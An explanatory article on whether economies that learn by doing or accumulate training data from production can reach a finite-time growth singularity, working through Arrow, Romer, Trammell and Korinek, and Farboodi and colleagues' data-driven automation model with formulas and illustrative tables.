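# Can an economy that learns by doing reach a finite-time growth singularity, and would it be slower than a software-only one?

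## Learning by doing, and growth that becomes infinite in finite time

A finite-time growth singularity is a date at which output becomes infinite in a mathematical model of an economy. In an economy that learns by doing, productivity rises with accumulated production, without any separate research effort. Such an economy can reach a singularity in these models, provided that capital can substitute for the inputs that do not grow and productivity keeps rising with experience. It would probably get there more slowly than AI systems that improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips, because its feedback loop depends on factories and construction, whereas a software loop needs no new building.

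Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which ordinary production generates data as a by-product, and the data make machines productive enough to take over more tasks. They prove that growth becomes infinite in finite time once the economy can also invest output in more machines. The theorem does not give the date. Working it out requires some mathematics and the economics of learning by doing, which dates to the early 1960s.

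### Stocks, growth rates and exponents

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the number of machines in a country. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as output per year. Investment is the flow that adds to the stock of capital, and capital here means machines, robots, chips and data centres: things that an economy can build out of its own output. A stock's growth rate is its yearly increase divided by its size, so a capital stock of 100 that gains 4 in a year grows at 4%. (The figures below assume continuous compounding, which shortens the algebra and barely matters at low growth rates.)

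An elasticity is the ratio of two percentage changes. If 1% more capital brings 0.3% more output, the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.3. In a formula like Y = K^0.3, the elasticity is the exponent, so disputes over explosive growth are often about whether some set of exponents adds up to more than one.

How a stock grows depends on how its size affects its own rate of increase. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the main patterns with one equation, dX/dt = cX^r, where dX/dt is the increase in the stock X per unit of time and c is a constant. When r = 0, growth is linear. The stock gains the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls as it gets bigger. When r = 1, the increase is proportional to the stock and growth is exponential, with a constant growth rate and doubling time (about 17 years at 4% a year). When r is greater than 1,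 growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

### The date of the singularity

Write the exponent r as 1 + φ. The number φ is the excess exponent, the amount by which the power exceeds one:

dX/dt = cX^(1+φ)

Dividing by X gives the growth rate, g = cX^φ. So whenever X rises by 1%, its growth rate rises by about φ%. Since X rises at rate g, the growth rate itself rises at rate φg, which means that dg/dt = φg². The easiest way to see where this leads is to turn the growth rate upside down. The quantity 1/g starts at 1/g0, where g0 is the initial growth rate, and falls by exactly φ every year. A quantity that falls at a steady pace hits zero, and when 1/g hits zero, g is infinite. The date, and the growth rate on the way there, are therefore

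T = 1/(φ × g0)

g(t) = g0/(1 − t/T)

and the stock itself follows X(t) = X0/(1 − t/T)^(1/φ). The constant c has dropped out. Anyone who knows how fast the stock is growing now, and by how much the exponent exceeds one, knows the date.

If a stock initially grows at 4% a year and has an excess exponent of 0.25, it becomes infinite after T = 1/(0.25 × 0.04) = 100 years. The table compares its path with that of a stock that keeps growing at 4%.

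| Years elapsed | Growth rate, hyperbolic path | Size of stock, hyperbolic path | Size of stock at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 5.3% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 8% | 16 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 16% | 256 | 20 |
| 90 | 40% | 10,000 | 37 |
| 99 | 400% | 100 million | 52 |

The first doubling takes 16 years, and each later one takes 16% less time than the one before. The two paths are hard to tell apart for a generation, and someone using ordinary economic statistics, with their recessions and revisions, might well be unable to do so.

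Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, did the same calculation for an economy that invests a fixed fraction s of its output and whose output is K^(1+h), where K is capital. He found that output becomes infinite after (K/Y)/(s × h) years. This is the formula above in other letters, since sY/K is the initial growth rate of capital. With a saving rate of 10%, a capital stock equal to one year's output and h = 0.05, it gives about 200 years. Groth (2015), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, assumes a capital stock of two years' output instead, which halves the initial growth rate to 5%, and gets 400 years. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that AI takes over its own engineering when it matches human engineers, that it is then improving as fast as processor performance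 (46% a year), and that φ equals one. The singularity follows 2.2 years later. These estimates differ only because they use different values for the initial growth rate and φ (Solow's h).

Solow meant his 200 years as a warning to theorists, because a group of growth models then in fashion needed returns to capital to be exactly constant. He distinguished a quantity that eventually passes any bound from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". An exponent above one, even by too little to detect, makes output infinite within a couple of centuries, while an exponent slightly below one makes growth peter out. This was his answer to the possible defense that a small departure from constant returns would do no harm for a very long time.

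### When explosive growth has no end date

Few real processes follow an exact power law, so it helps to have a test that works for any relation between a stock and its increase. Let dX/dt = f(X). Climbing a small step dX takes a time of dX/f(X). Adding up the steps from the present level to infinity gives the total time:

T = ∫ dX/f(X), from X0 to infinity

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity at that date, and otherwise there is none. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f must stay positive at every level of the stock, since otherwise the stock stops growing. Solow gave the same test in a footnote. For f(X) = cX^(1+φ), the integral is 1/(φ × g0), as expected.

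The test shows that growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite in finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where A is the capability of an AI system. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is explosive in the sense that its percentage rate keeps rising. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A takes forever to reach infinity. The solution is A0 raised to the power e^t, an exponential inside an exponential. The growth rate itself grows at a constant percentage rate on this path, whereas on a hyperbolic path that percentage rate also rises.

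Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their literature survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, follow earlier economists in calling the two outcomes Type I and Type II growth explosions. Type I means that the growth rate eventually exceeds every bound, and Type II means that output becomes infinite at a finite date. In their example of Type II, which has an excess exponent of one, technology doubles in the first period, again in the next half period, then in the next quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of the second period.

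In equations of this kind, the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow. A log A falls within it, but raising the logarithm to any power above one makes growth singular again. Ord describes one process that would land in the gap, a population of AI researchers in which each member's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number because spillovers between them are weak. Kendiukhov gets the same result when the growth rate of AI depends logarithmically on the intelligence of its engineer. The gap becomes much wider once each turn of the feedback loop needs some minimum time, which Ord calls the generation time.

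Whether the integral converges depends entirely on how f behaves at enormous values of X, about which nobody has any evidence. When T is finite, its size depends mostly on f at values of X close to today's, because X grows slowly there. In the 100-year example, half of the time passes before the stock has grown sixteenfold. An estimate of φ from today's economy could therefore give a fair idea of how quickly growth speeds up over the next few doublings, but almost no idea of whether it ends in a true singularity.

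### How modellers read a singularity

Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models believes the quantity will really become infinite. The usual reading is that the equation stops applying before T, when a force that the model leaves out takes over. Trammell and Korinek make the same point about output in an earlier version (2020) of their survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*. They argue that physics rules out both infinite production and eternal exponential growth, so the realistic possibility is a path that resembles the explosive one until land, energy or some other limit constrains it. Kendiukhov cites two physicists, Johansen and Sornette, who treat a singularity as a marker for an abrupt change of regime, like the point at which a liquid boils.

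The best-known test case is human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster did not believe that this would happen, but the curve described the data well. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the series with data up to 2023 and found a hyperbolic regime that began around 1700 and pointed to a singularity in 2030. Kendiukhov dates the break from the hyperbolic trend to about 1970, so the pattern held for more than 250 years and broke roughly 60 years before the predicted singularity.

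Such a model can still describe how growth accelerates even if the singularity never arrives. The formula for g(t) implies that the growth rate reaches any given level G when 1/(φ × G) years remain. With φ = 0.25, growth reaches 40% a year ten years before the singularity and 100% a year four years before it. If some physical limit stops the process after a thousandfold increase, the model still describes the first 82 of its 100 years. By then growth would have passed 20% a year, which would be very unusual even without a singularity.

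### Arrow, Romer and the limit that labour sets

In the growth theory of the 1950s, technology improved simply because time passed. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts how Kenneth Arrow criticized this assumption in 1962. Arrow wrote that projecting a trend was "a confession of ignorance" and gave policymakers nothing to act on. *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow 1971, a reprint of the 1962 paper) starts from the finding that more capital per worker cannot by itself explain the rise in incomes. Arrow proposed that experience also made workers more productive.

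Arrow cited the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright, who found in 1936 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was proportional to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of the number built cut the hours per airframe by about 21%. Groth retells another of Arrow's cases, the Horndal iron works in Sweden, which made no new investment for fifteen years while output per hour rose by close to 2% a year. In American shipyards during the Second World War, the hours needed to build a Liberty ship, a type of cargo vessel, fell by 12 to 24% with each doubling of cumulative output.

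Arrow carried this over to the whole economy. As Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, describes the model, a firm's productivity depends on the cumulative investment of its entire industry, because what one firm learns soon becomes public. A simplified version, which Groth uses, needs two equations:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

A = K^λ

Output Y comes from capital K and labour L, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital while technology stays the same. A is the productivity of labour. It rises with the capital stock, which serves as a measure of all the building that the economy has done so far. The learning exponent λ gives the percentage rise in A from 1% more capital. Putting the second equation into the first makes output proportional to K^(α + λ(1−α)) when labour is constant. If the economy invests a fixed fraction of output and capital does not wear out,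 the excess exponent of capital is

φ = α + λ(1−α) − 1 = (1−α)(λ−1)

The factor 1−α is positive, so everything turns on whether λ is above or below one.

When the exponent is below one, as in Arrow's case, growth with a fixed labour force slows towards zero. With α and λ both at a third, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 47%, so each machine yields less output to reinvest than the previous one did. Growth can continue only if the labour force grows. If it grows at rate n, output settles at a growth rate of n/(1−λ), so a labour force that expands by 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. Romer points out that Arrow and his followers chose their assumptions partly to secure this result. They used their models to find the best path of consumption over an infinite future, and if consumption can grow too fast, the sum to be maximised is infinite and no best path exists. Under their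 assumptions, income per head grows faster where population grows faster and stops growing where population is constant, a prediction that Romer found hard to reconcile with the facts.

When λ = 1, capital grows exponentially with a fixed labour force. Textbooks call this the Romer case. When λ is above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if the labour force stays fixed. With λ = 1.2, α = 1/3 and capital initially growing at 4% a year, φ is 0.13 and output becomes infinite in about 190 years.

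The learning exponents measured in factories are well below one. An exponent above one would mean that each doubling of experience more than halves the labour needed per unit. Groth relays Solow's remark that the hours for successive airframes would then form a series with a finite sum, so a finite amount of labour could build an infinite number of aircraft. Groth calculates that the Liberty ship figures imply an exponent between 0.17 and 0.35, and the airframe figure is one third. These estimates are for single yards and factories, and some learning spills over between industries, so the figure for a whole economy could be higher. Groth guesses, very tentatively, that anything much above two thirds is implausible. So as long as people have to do part of the work and their number is fixed, learning by doing at the strengths measured so far does not produce a singularity in this model.

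Romer's 1986 model makes stronger assumptions than the textbook case named after him. Firms invest deliberately in research, so it is not pure learning by doing, and knowledge has an increasing marginal product, meaning that each extra unit adds more to output than the last. This would normally lead to a blow-up. Romer prevents it by assuming strong diminishing returns in research itself, which set a maximum rate at which knowledge can grow. The growth rate of output can then rise every year forever without passing a ceiling. As evidence, Romer cited productivity growth in the leading economy of each period, which rose from about zero in the eighteenth-century Netherlands to 1.4% a year in Britain between 1820 and 1890 and 2.3% in the United States between 1890 and 1979. The series is short, and the rise has not continued. Trammell and Korinek describe technology growth as roughly constant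 over the long run and declining in recent decades.

### What changes when machines do the work

Now let machines take the place of workers. Robots do whatever L did, and robots are capital. If they make up a constant share of the capital stock, L is proportional to K, and output becomes proportional to

K^α (AK)^(1−α) = K × A^(1−α) = K^(1 + λ(1−α))

The excess exponent is now λ(1−α), which is positive for any positive λ. An economy with α and λ both at a third had no singularity at any date while its workforce was fixed. With the workers replaced, and capital growing at 4% at the start, the formula puts the date at about 112 years. If experience makes all capital more productive, including the machines that people used to operate, output is simply AK, the excess exponent equals λ, and the date moves up to 75 years. (These figures are illustrations and come from none of the works cited.)

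Solow thought that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect exactly constant returns to capital, but full automation gives a reason to expect them. In the earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Korinek justify the standard assumption of constant returns to scale by observing that a second Earth, with all the labour and capital of the first, would presumably double output. When capital does everything that labour did, doubling capital doubles all the inputs, at least if land and raw materials never run short. The exponent on capital then reaches one, and even weak learning pushes it past one.

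Full automation may be more than the argument needs. Trammell and Korinek analyse an economy, inspired by work of the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines do a fraction a of all tasks and people do the rest:

Y = (AK)^a L^(1−a)

Here A is the productivity of machines, and it improves as a by-product of production: dA/dt = θ A^p Y^q, with θ and q positive and p below one. (They write φ for p and λ for q; neither is the quantity that bears that letter here.) A negative p means that improvements get harder to find as they accumulate. Growth explodes, they show, once the automated fraction passes

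a = (1−p)/(1−p+q)

Setting q = 1 allows a comparison with Arrow's model. Productivity is then a power of cumulative output, with exponent 1/(1−p), which is the λ of the earlier equations, and the threshold simplifies to 1/(1+λ). The simple model gives the same threshold. Substituting A = K^λ into its production function makes output proportional to K^(a(1+λ)), and this exponent exceeds one when a exceeds 1/(1+λ). For the airframe exponent of one third, the threshold is three quarters. As λ falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards one, and full automation becomes necessary.

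This is consistent with the finding that fixed labour blocks a singularity unless λ exceeds one, because experience improves different things in the two models. In Arrow's model it raises the productivity of labour, while in Trammell and Korinek's it raises that of machines, whose weight in production grows with a. Here, a 1% gain in machine productivity raises output as much as a gain of a/(1−a)% in labour productivity, which is 0.5% when a is one third and 3% when a is three quarters. The condition that λ exceed one still holds if learning is measured as the equivalent gain in labour productivity, but automation makes it far easier to meet.

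The next table covers the case λ = 1/3. Below the threshold, the long-run growth rate of output comes from Trammell and Korinek's formula, assuming that the labour force grows by 1% a year. Above the threshold, the time to the singularity is T = 1/(φ × g0), assuming fixed labour, capital that does not depreciate and initial capital growth of 4%.

| Fraction of tasks that machines do | Long-run outcome |
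|---|---|
| One third | Output grows at 1.2% a year |
| 50% | Output grows at 1.5% a year |
| 60% | Output grows at 2% a year |
| 70% | Output grows at 4.5% a year |
| 74% | Output grows at 19.5% a year |
| 80% | Singularity after 375 years |
| 90% | Singularity after 125 years |
| 100% | Singularity after 75 years |

At the threshold, with a growing labour force, Trammell and Korinek find a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. Above the threshold, a singularity occurs even if the labour force is constant. Crossing the threshold greatly changes the mathematics but perhaps matters less to people alive at the time, because an economy heading for a singularity in 375 years would for generations grow more slowly than one growing at a steady 19.5%.

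The thresholds below 100% depend on the strong assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, as in a Cobb–Douglas production function. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and when it is one, enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Trammell and Korinek note that most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole are well below one. If the same is true of tasks, the tasks that people still do cap output however productive machines become, and a singularity can't happen until the share of those tasks shrinks towards zero. How that share shrinks is outside their model, where the modeller picks the automated fraction. Farboodi and colleagues replace experience with data and let the economy determine the fraction, based on whether a machine or a worker is cheaper for each task.

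## How data from production drives automation when capital is fixed

Farboodi and colleagues first consider an economy with fixed capital and labour, where only data accumulates. Under most conditions, machines end up doing all the work. But each additional share of the work takes longer to automate than the last, and growth slows towards zero. The researchers suggest that fixed capital might approximate a shorter period in which supply chains keep computing capacity from expanding quickly.

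### Tasks, machines and data

The economy makes one final good out of a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. (With a continuum, the share of tasks that machines do can take any value between 0 and 100%.) If the economy does an amount y_i of task i, its output is

Y = [∫ y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. To see what σ does, start with equal amounts of every task, then make half of the tasks free and unlimited while the other half stay as they were. With σ = 0.5, output can only double. With σ = 2, it grows without limit. Economists call tasks complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

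Inside a task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes: the task's output is simply what its workers produce plus what its machines produce. Choose units so that one worker produces one unit of any task per period. One machine then produces

m = f × D^η

D is the stock of data for that task, and η, the returns to data, lies between zero and one. At η = 0.2, doubling the data makes machines 15% more productive, and doubling their productivity takes 32 times as much data. The form comes from the finding that language models' errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. The authors assume that economic productivity is the inverse of these errors, perhaps raised to some power, and they call this assumption substantial.

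The factor f measures how well a task turns data into machine productivity, and it differs between tasks. It might be low for long, many-step jobs in which a system learns only at the end whether it succeeded, and high for tasks where video or easy checking provides plenty of feedback.

The data stock of a task is its initial level plus all the output of that task since then. A surgeon's operations add to the data on surgery just as a robot's would, so in the model labour trains its own replacement. Employers have begun to collect such records deliberately. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the logging, the company let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time.

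Unlike experience in Arrow's model, data here is specific to each task and makes machines rather than workers more productive. It never wears out, and every producer can use it for free.

The equation assumes that machines are somewhat productive from the first record, which is too optimistic. Current AI systems are useless for many real tasks, and AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data separately from their ordinary work. Farboodi and colleagues think this may be a temporary "cold start" problem. They also sketch a variant in which machine productivity stays at zero until f × D^η exceeds some hurdle C, which requires a data stock of (C/f)^(1/η). With η = 0.2, the exponent 1/η is 5, so a task with twice the hurdle needs 32 times the data before machines can begin.

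### How prices set the automation boundary

At any given moment the data stocks are fixed, and firms choose between workers and machines on cost. Let w be the wage, r the price of renting a machine, and m the number of workers whose output one machine matches in a given task. A unit of the task costs w with labour and r/m with capital, so firms use machines wherever m is greater than r/w. If a machine costs three times as much per day as a worker, firms use it for the tasks in which it does the work of more than three people.

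If we order the tasks from 0 to 1 by falling machine productivity, machines do every task up to some point γ, the automation boundary, and people do the rest. The prices of capital and labour depend in turn on γ. If machines did only a few tasks, the whole capital stock would be used in those tasks and labour would have to cover all the others. Capital would then be cheap and labour expensive, so firms would automate the next task. As γ rises, the price of capital relative to labour, r/w, rises and the productivity of machines in the marginal task falls, so the two are equal at exactly one value of γ.

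Automation in this model depends on prices as well as capability. People may keep doing a task that a machine could do faster, because the machine is worth more in another task.

The case in which all tasks are alike can be solved with very little algebra. Set f to one and give every task the same data stock. The economy then produces the same amount of each task, so that L workers spread over a share 1−γ of the tasks must produce as much per task as K machines spread over a share γ:

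Y = L/(1−γ) = K × D^η/γ

Solving for output and for labour's share of tasks gives

Y = L + K × D^η

1−γ = L/(L + K × D^η)

The elasticity σ has dropped out because it matters only when the economy does more of some tasks than others. If the machines can together produce a third of what the workers produce, they do 25% of the tasks. With η = 0.2, doubling the data raises that share to 27.7%. Reaching 50% takes 243 times the original data, and reaching 90% takes about 14 million times.

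### When machines end up doing everything

Farboodi and colleagues prove that in the general case, where tasks differ, the share of tasks that machines do approaches 100% whenever the elasticity σ is at most 1/η, for any starting data and any bounded differences in f. When η = 0.2, this covers every elasticity up to five.

The threshold comes from a race between tasks. Among the tasks that machines do, firms allocate capital in such a way that the output of each is proportional to m^σ, which equals f^σ × D^(ση). Since output is also new data, a task with 1% more data generates about ση% more new data. This is the test of whether an exponent exceeds one, applied this time to the data of one task relative to another. If ση is below one, a task that is ahead gains data at a lower percentage rate than one that is behind, and the ratio between any two tasks settles at

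D_i/D_j = (f_i/f_j)^(σ/(1−ση))

If ση is above one, the leader pulls further and further ahead.

The ratio of data between two tasks can settle at a very uneven level. Suppose η = 0.2 and one task has twice the f of the other. At σ = 0.5, the task with the higher f ends up with about 1.5 times as much data. At σ = 4, it ends up with about a million times as much, and machines are 32 times as productive in it as in the other. The theorem covers both cases, but it describes only the limit, and at σ = 4 an economy could look badly unbalanced for a very long time.

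The reason a settled ratio leads to full automation depends on whether tasks are complements. If they are, automation can't stop for good at any boundary. Suppose it did. Machines would keep improving at the tasks below the boundary, those tasks would become abundant and cheap, and spending would shift to the tasks that people do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The price of capital relative to labour would fall towards zero. Meanwhile, the people working just above the boundary would keep generating data, so machines would also get better at their tasks. Firms would eventually replace those people with machines, which would move the boundary. This argument doesn't need the power law. When tasks are complements, any relation between data and machine productivity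 gives full automation in the limit, provided that productivity has no ceiling.

When σ lies between one and 1/η, automation continues even though capital shifts towards the tasks at which it is already good, because diminishing returns to data keep the productivity gap between its best and worst tasks bounded. If the boundary between automated tasks and the rest stayed fixed, the price of capital relative to labour would therefore stay bounded too, while machine productivity in the marginal task kept rising. Machines would eventually become cheaper than labour in that task as well.

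### When automation stalls

When σ is above 1/η, the tasks with the most data attract a growing share of the capital. More capital raises their output, which generates more data, and firms bid up the price of machines until using them in data-poor tasks becomes unprofitable. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if tasks also differ enough in f, automation is never completed.

The condition requires that, for every marginal task beyond some point in the ordering, f is less than (σ−1)/σ times the average f of the tasks before it, which machines do better. At σ = 5.5 the factor is 0.82. If f falls in a straight line from one to nearly zero, the condition holds for all tasks beyond about the 31% mark, so automation can never rise past 31%. An economy that starts with more automation than that loses some of it. In the paper's simulation with σ = 5.5 and η = 0.2, people take back tasks from machines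 while data accumulates in a few capital-intensive tasks.

Machines in this economy still become infinitely productive at every task, including those that people do. People stay employed because machines are even more productive at other tasks.

When η is 0.2, a stall requires an elasticity σ above five, far higher than most of the estimates for capital and labour that Trammell and Korinek cite. Those estimates measure something different from σ, but if σ is at all similar, a stall is unlikely unless the returns to data are close to one, which would lower the threshold to just above one.

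### Data that spills over between tasks

So far, data from each task has raised productivity only in that task, but real AI systems transfer some of what they learn between tasks. The model therefore replaces D in the productivity equation with effective data, a weighted sum of the data stocks of all tasks. Each weight measures how much a record from one task helps with another. Farboodi and colleagues call the economy connected if data from any task can reach any other, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks, within a limited number of steps and with some minimum strength. In a connected economy, automation becomes complete for every value of σ and every η between zero and one, however unequal the tasks are.

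Each time the economy's total data doubles, the tasks that already have a decent amount of effective data produce at least a fixed fraction of the new data, and neighbouring tasks receive a share of it. The proof shows that, after a limited number of doublings, this spread leaves every task with effective data equal to at least a fixed fraction of the total. If people kept a fixed share of the tasks, the price of capital relative to labour could rise only about as fast as machine productivity to the power (σ−1)/σ. At σ = 5.5, a doubling of machine productivity would raise the relative price of machines by about 76%. Because productivity would grow faster than that price, machines would eventually undercut people in every task.

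The theorem's conclusion is strong partly because its assumptions are strong. Effective data is a weighted sum, so enough records of one activity can make up for having none of another. Even a tiny weight on an infinite stock gives an infinite total, so if coding data is slightly useful for surgery, enough of it will eventually automate surgery. The paper notes that fine-tuning a model on emails might help it with copywriting but not with steering a car, and that computer scientists fiercely debate how far AI systems generalise. It also mentions an alternative in which a task needs several kinds of data together and, in the extreme case, the scarcest kind determines how quickly the task is automated.

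Both theorems about full automation also assume a fixed set of tasks. If new tasks keep appearing, people have an advantage in them while data on them is scarce, but their work also produces the data that later automates those tasks. Whether people keep an advantage depends on how fast new tasks appear and how much data from older tasks helps automate the new ones.

### Why wages stagnate

In the symmetric case, output is L + K × D^η, so an extra worker adds one unit of output no matter how much data there is. In a competitive economy, the wage therefore stays at one, and all the growth goes to the owners of capital. Labour's share of income equals its share of tasks, and both shrink towards zero.

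When tasks differ, wages rise for a while. Better machines make the output of other tasks abundant, which raises the value of the tasks people still do, but people also crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. Farboodi and colleagues prove that these effects cancel in the long run when σ is at most 1/η, so wages settle at a constant. If automation stalls instead, the crowding stops and wages grow without limit. For machines of any given quality, complementarity between tasks protects workers because it makes them the bottleneck. But it also leads the economy to do more of the tasks on which machines lack data, which generates the data needed to automate them.

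Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI can do any work given enough compute and the stock of compute grows without limit. Wages converge to the value of the compute needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of income converges to zero. The compute needed per unit of work settles at a constant in Restrepo's model, whereas machines keep improving in Farboodi and colleagues' model. That improvement should favour labour when tasks are complements, but displacement is strong enough to cancel the effect.

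### A long tail of human work

Full automation in the limit could mean within a decade or within a million years. The symmetric case is again the quickest way to an answer. Each task's data grows by the task's output, so

dD/dt = L + K × D^η

Once machines produce nearly everything, the first term hardly matters, and what remains is a power law with exponent η. Since η is below one, the excess exponent is η − 1, a negative number. So the inverse of the growth rate, instead of falling steadily to zero, rises by 1 − η every year. The solution, counting time from a start with little data, is that D grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), machine productivity grows in proportion to t^(η/(1−η)), and labour's share of tasks falls as

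1−γ ∝ t^(−η/(1−η))

Farboodi and colleagues prove that the same exponent applies to economies with unequal tasks, as long as σ is below 1/η. Their proof bounds labour's share above and below by expressions that both fall at this rate.

With η = 0.2 the exponent is a quarter, so halving labour's share takes 16 times as long as it has taken to get there. If people do 2% of tasks after 100 years, they do 1% after 1,600 years and half a percent after 25,600. The pace is extremely sensitive to η:

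| Returns to data (η) | Exponent η/(1−η) | Factor by which elapsed time must rise to halve labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 512 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.2 |

The power law describes the late phase. Early on, most of the economy's data is inherited, and the boundary advances at a roughly steady pace because a year of production adds little to the large stock. The advance slows when newly accumulated data starts to exceed the inherited data. In one of the paper's simulations, with η = 0.2, automation looks like a sudden jump on a long time scale and tapers off when machines do about 95% of tasks. When the early part of the curve is magnified 100,000 times, it is nearly a straight line. The simulation does not use calendar years, so the jump could be slow by human standards.

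The symmetric equations give some idea of the years involved. Suppose that people do half of all tasks, that the inherited data equals 20 years of current production, and that η is 0.2. After 25 years people still do 46% of tasks. They get down to 40% after about 114 years and to 25% after about 2,800. (This calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the works cited.)

When tasks are complements, Farboodi and colleagues find in simulations that letting each task learn from more of the others makes little difference, since data is already fairly balanced. Making all these spillovers stronger gives automation a one-time boost but leaves its long-run speed unchanged. In the symmetric case, doubling their strength has the same long-run effect as doubling the time elapsed, which at η = 0.2 lowers labour's share of tasks by about 16%. Spillovers matter much more when σ is above 1/η,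 because they then make the boundary advance slowly instead of retreating.

Some of the delay is a market failure, because no firm accounts for the data its production generates for others to use later. When σ is below 1/η, a planner who accounted for this benefit would initially move more capital to the data-poor tasks. In a simulation with two groups of tasks, this speeds up automation.

### When software races ahead

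Averages over all tasks can hide a great deal of unevenness along the way. Farboodi and colleagues therefore split the economy into a core, such as software and coding, and a periphery that contains everything else. The core has more data to begin with, uses it better, and shares it freely among its own tasks, while little of it is useful outside. At first machines do only the core tasks. They enter the periphery when their productivity there, m_P, reaches

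m_P = [Lα/(K(1−α))]^(1/σ) × m_C^((σ−1)/σ)

where α is the core's share of all tasks and m_C is the productivity of machines in the core. The right-hand side is the price of capital relative to labour just before the periphery starts to automate.

Stronger data feedback inside the core raises m_C. According to the paper, this can delay automation elsewhere because the core "sucks up capital", but the paper's formula implies that the delay happens only when σ is above one. At σ = 2, a fourfold rise in core productivity doubles the standard that machines in the periphery have to meet. At σ = 0.5, a doubling of core productivity halves that standard, because cheap, abundant software makes everything else the bottleneck and capital moves there.

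Even with σ above one, the delay isn't certain, because a faster core also produces more data, some of which improves machines in the periphery. The delay is most likely when this spillover is small, as it would be if AI systems learned almost nothing about nursing or plumbing from code. So someone who expects rapid automation of software to delay automation in the rest of the economy has to believe both that software is a good substitute for other work and that its data is of little use in automating that work.

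### Growth that fades

Since labour and capital are fixed, all growth in output comes from better machines. In the late phase of the symmetric economy, output is proportional to t^(η/(1−η)), so its growth rate is η/(1−η) divided by t. With η = 0.2, output grows by 2.5% a year after 10 years, 1% after 25 years and 0.25% after 100. Raising η to 0.5 quadruples these rates. In both cases the growth rate falls towards zero, though output eventually passes any given level.

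Data has more limited benefits in an earlier model, *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), where firms use data from their transactions to forecast things like demand and costs. Young firms can have increasing returns for a time, because more data leads to more sales, which produce more data. In the long run, returns diminish because forecast errors can't fall below zero and some randomness is impossible to forecast. Old data also loses its value as conditions change. Data alone therefore can't sustain growth in this model either, and output again hits a limit. In the newer model, data that trains machines to do a fixed task has no such limit on its usefulness, because a record of how someone did the task stays useful forever.

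In the newer model, only data accumulates. The amount of new data per year is roughly K × D^η, so with capital K fixed, each doubling of the data stock D raises that amount by only 15% at η = 0.2. But the capital behind AI has been growing rapidly. Farboodi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If K rises in proportion to D, the exponent on data becomes 1 + η instead of η, and growth speeds up.

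## How data and capital together produce a finite-time singularity

When an economy can also invest in machines, data and capital speed up each other's growth. Better-trained machines produce more output, some of that output becomes new machines, and the larger stock of machines generates more data. Farboodi and colleagues prove that this loop makes output infinite at a finite date, however weak the returns to data and however quickly machines wear out. That date could still be very distant. It is about 167 years away if machines already do nearly all the work, η is 0.2, and the stocks of data and machines are both growing at 3% a year.

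### What the theorem states

The economy has the same tasks, workers and machines as before, plus a household that owns the capital. The household earns wages and a return on its wealth, and it decides at every moment how much to consume and how much to save as new capital. It values a consumption level c at c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) and discounts the future at a rate ρ. The parameter θ measures how strongly it dislikes uneven consumption over time. A household with a high θ that expects to be richer later wants to consume more now, so it saves less.

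According to Proposition 7 of the paper, there is a feasible and optimal path on which output and consumption become unbounded at a finite date T. As time approaches T, their growth rates go to infinity, and the share of tasks that machines do goes to 100%.

A path is feasible if it satisfies the household's budget constraint. A feasible path is optimal if it either meets the standard Euler and transversality conditions or gives the household infinite total discounted utility. The Euler condition requires consumption to grow at the return on saving minus ρ, all divided by θ, so the household can't gain by moving consumption from one date to another. The transversality condition rules out building up wealth that never gets used.

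This second route makes the theorem weaker than it sounds when θ is one or less. Utility then has no upper limit, so any path that reaches the singularity and keeps consumption infinite afterwards gives infinite utility. Saving 5% of income and saving 50% would both be optimal by this definition. When θ is above one, utility has an upper limit, and the ordinary conditions determine how much the household saves.

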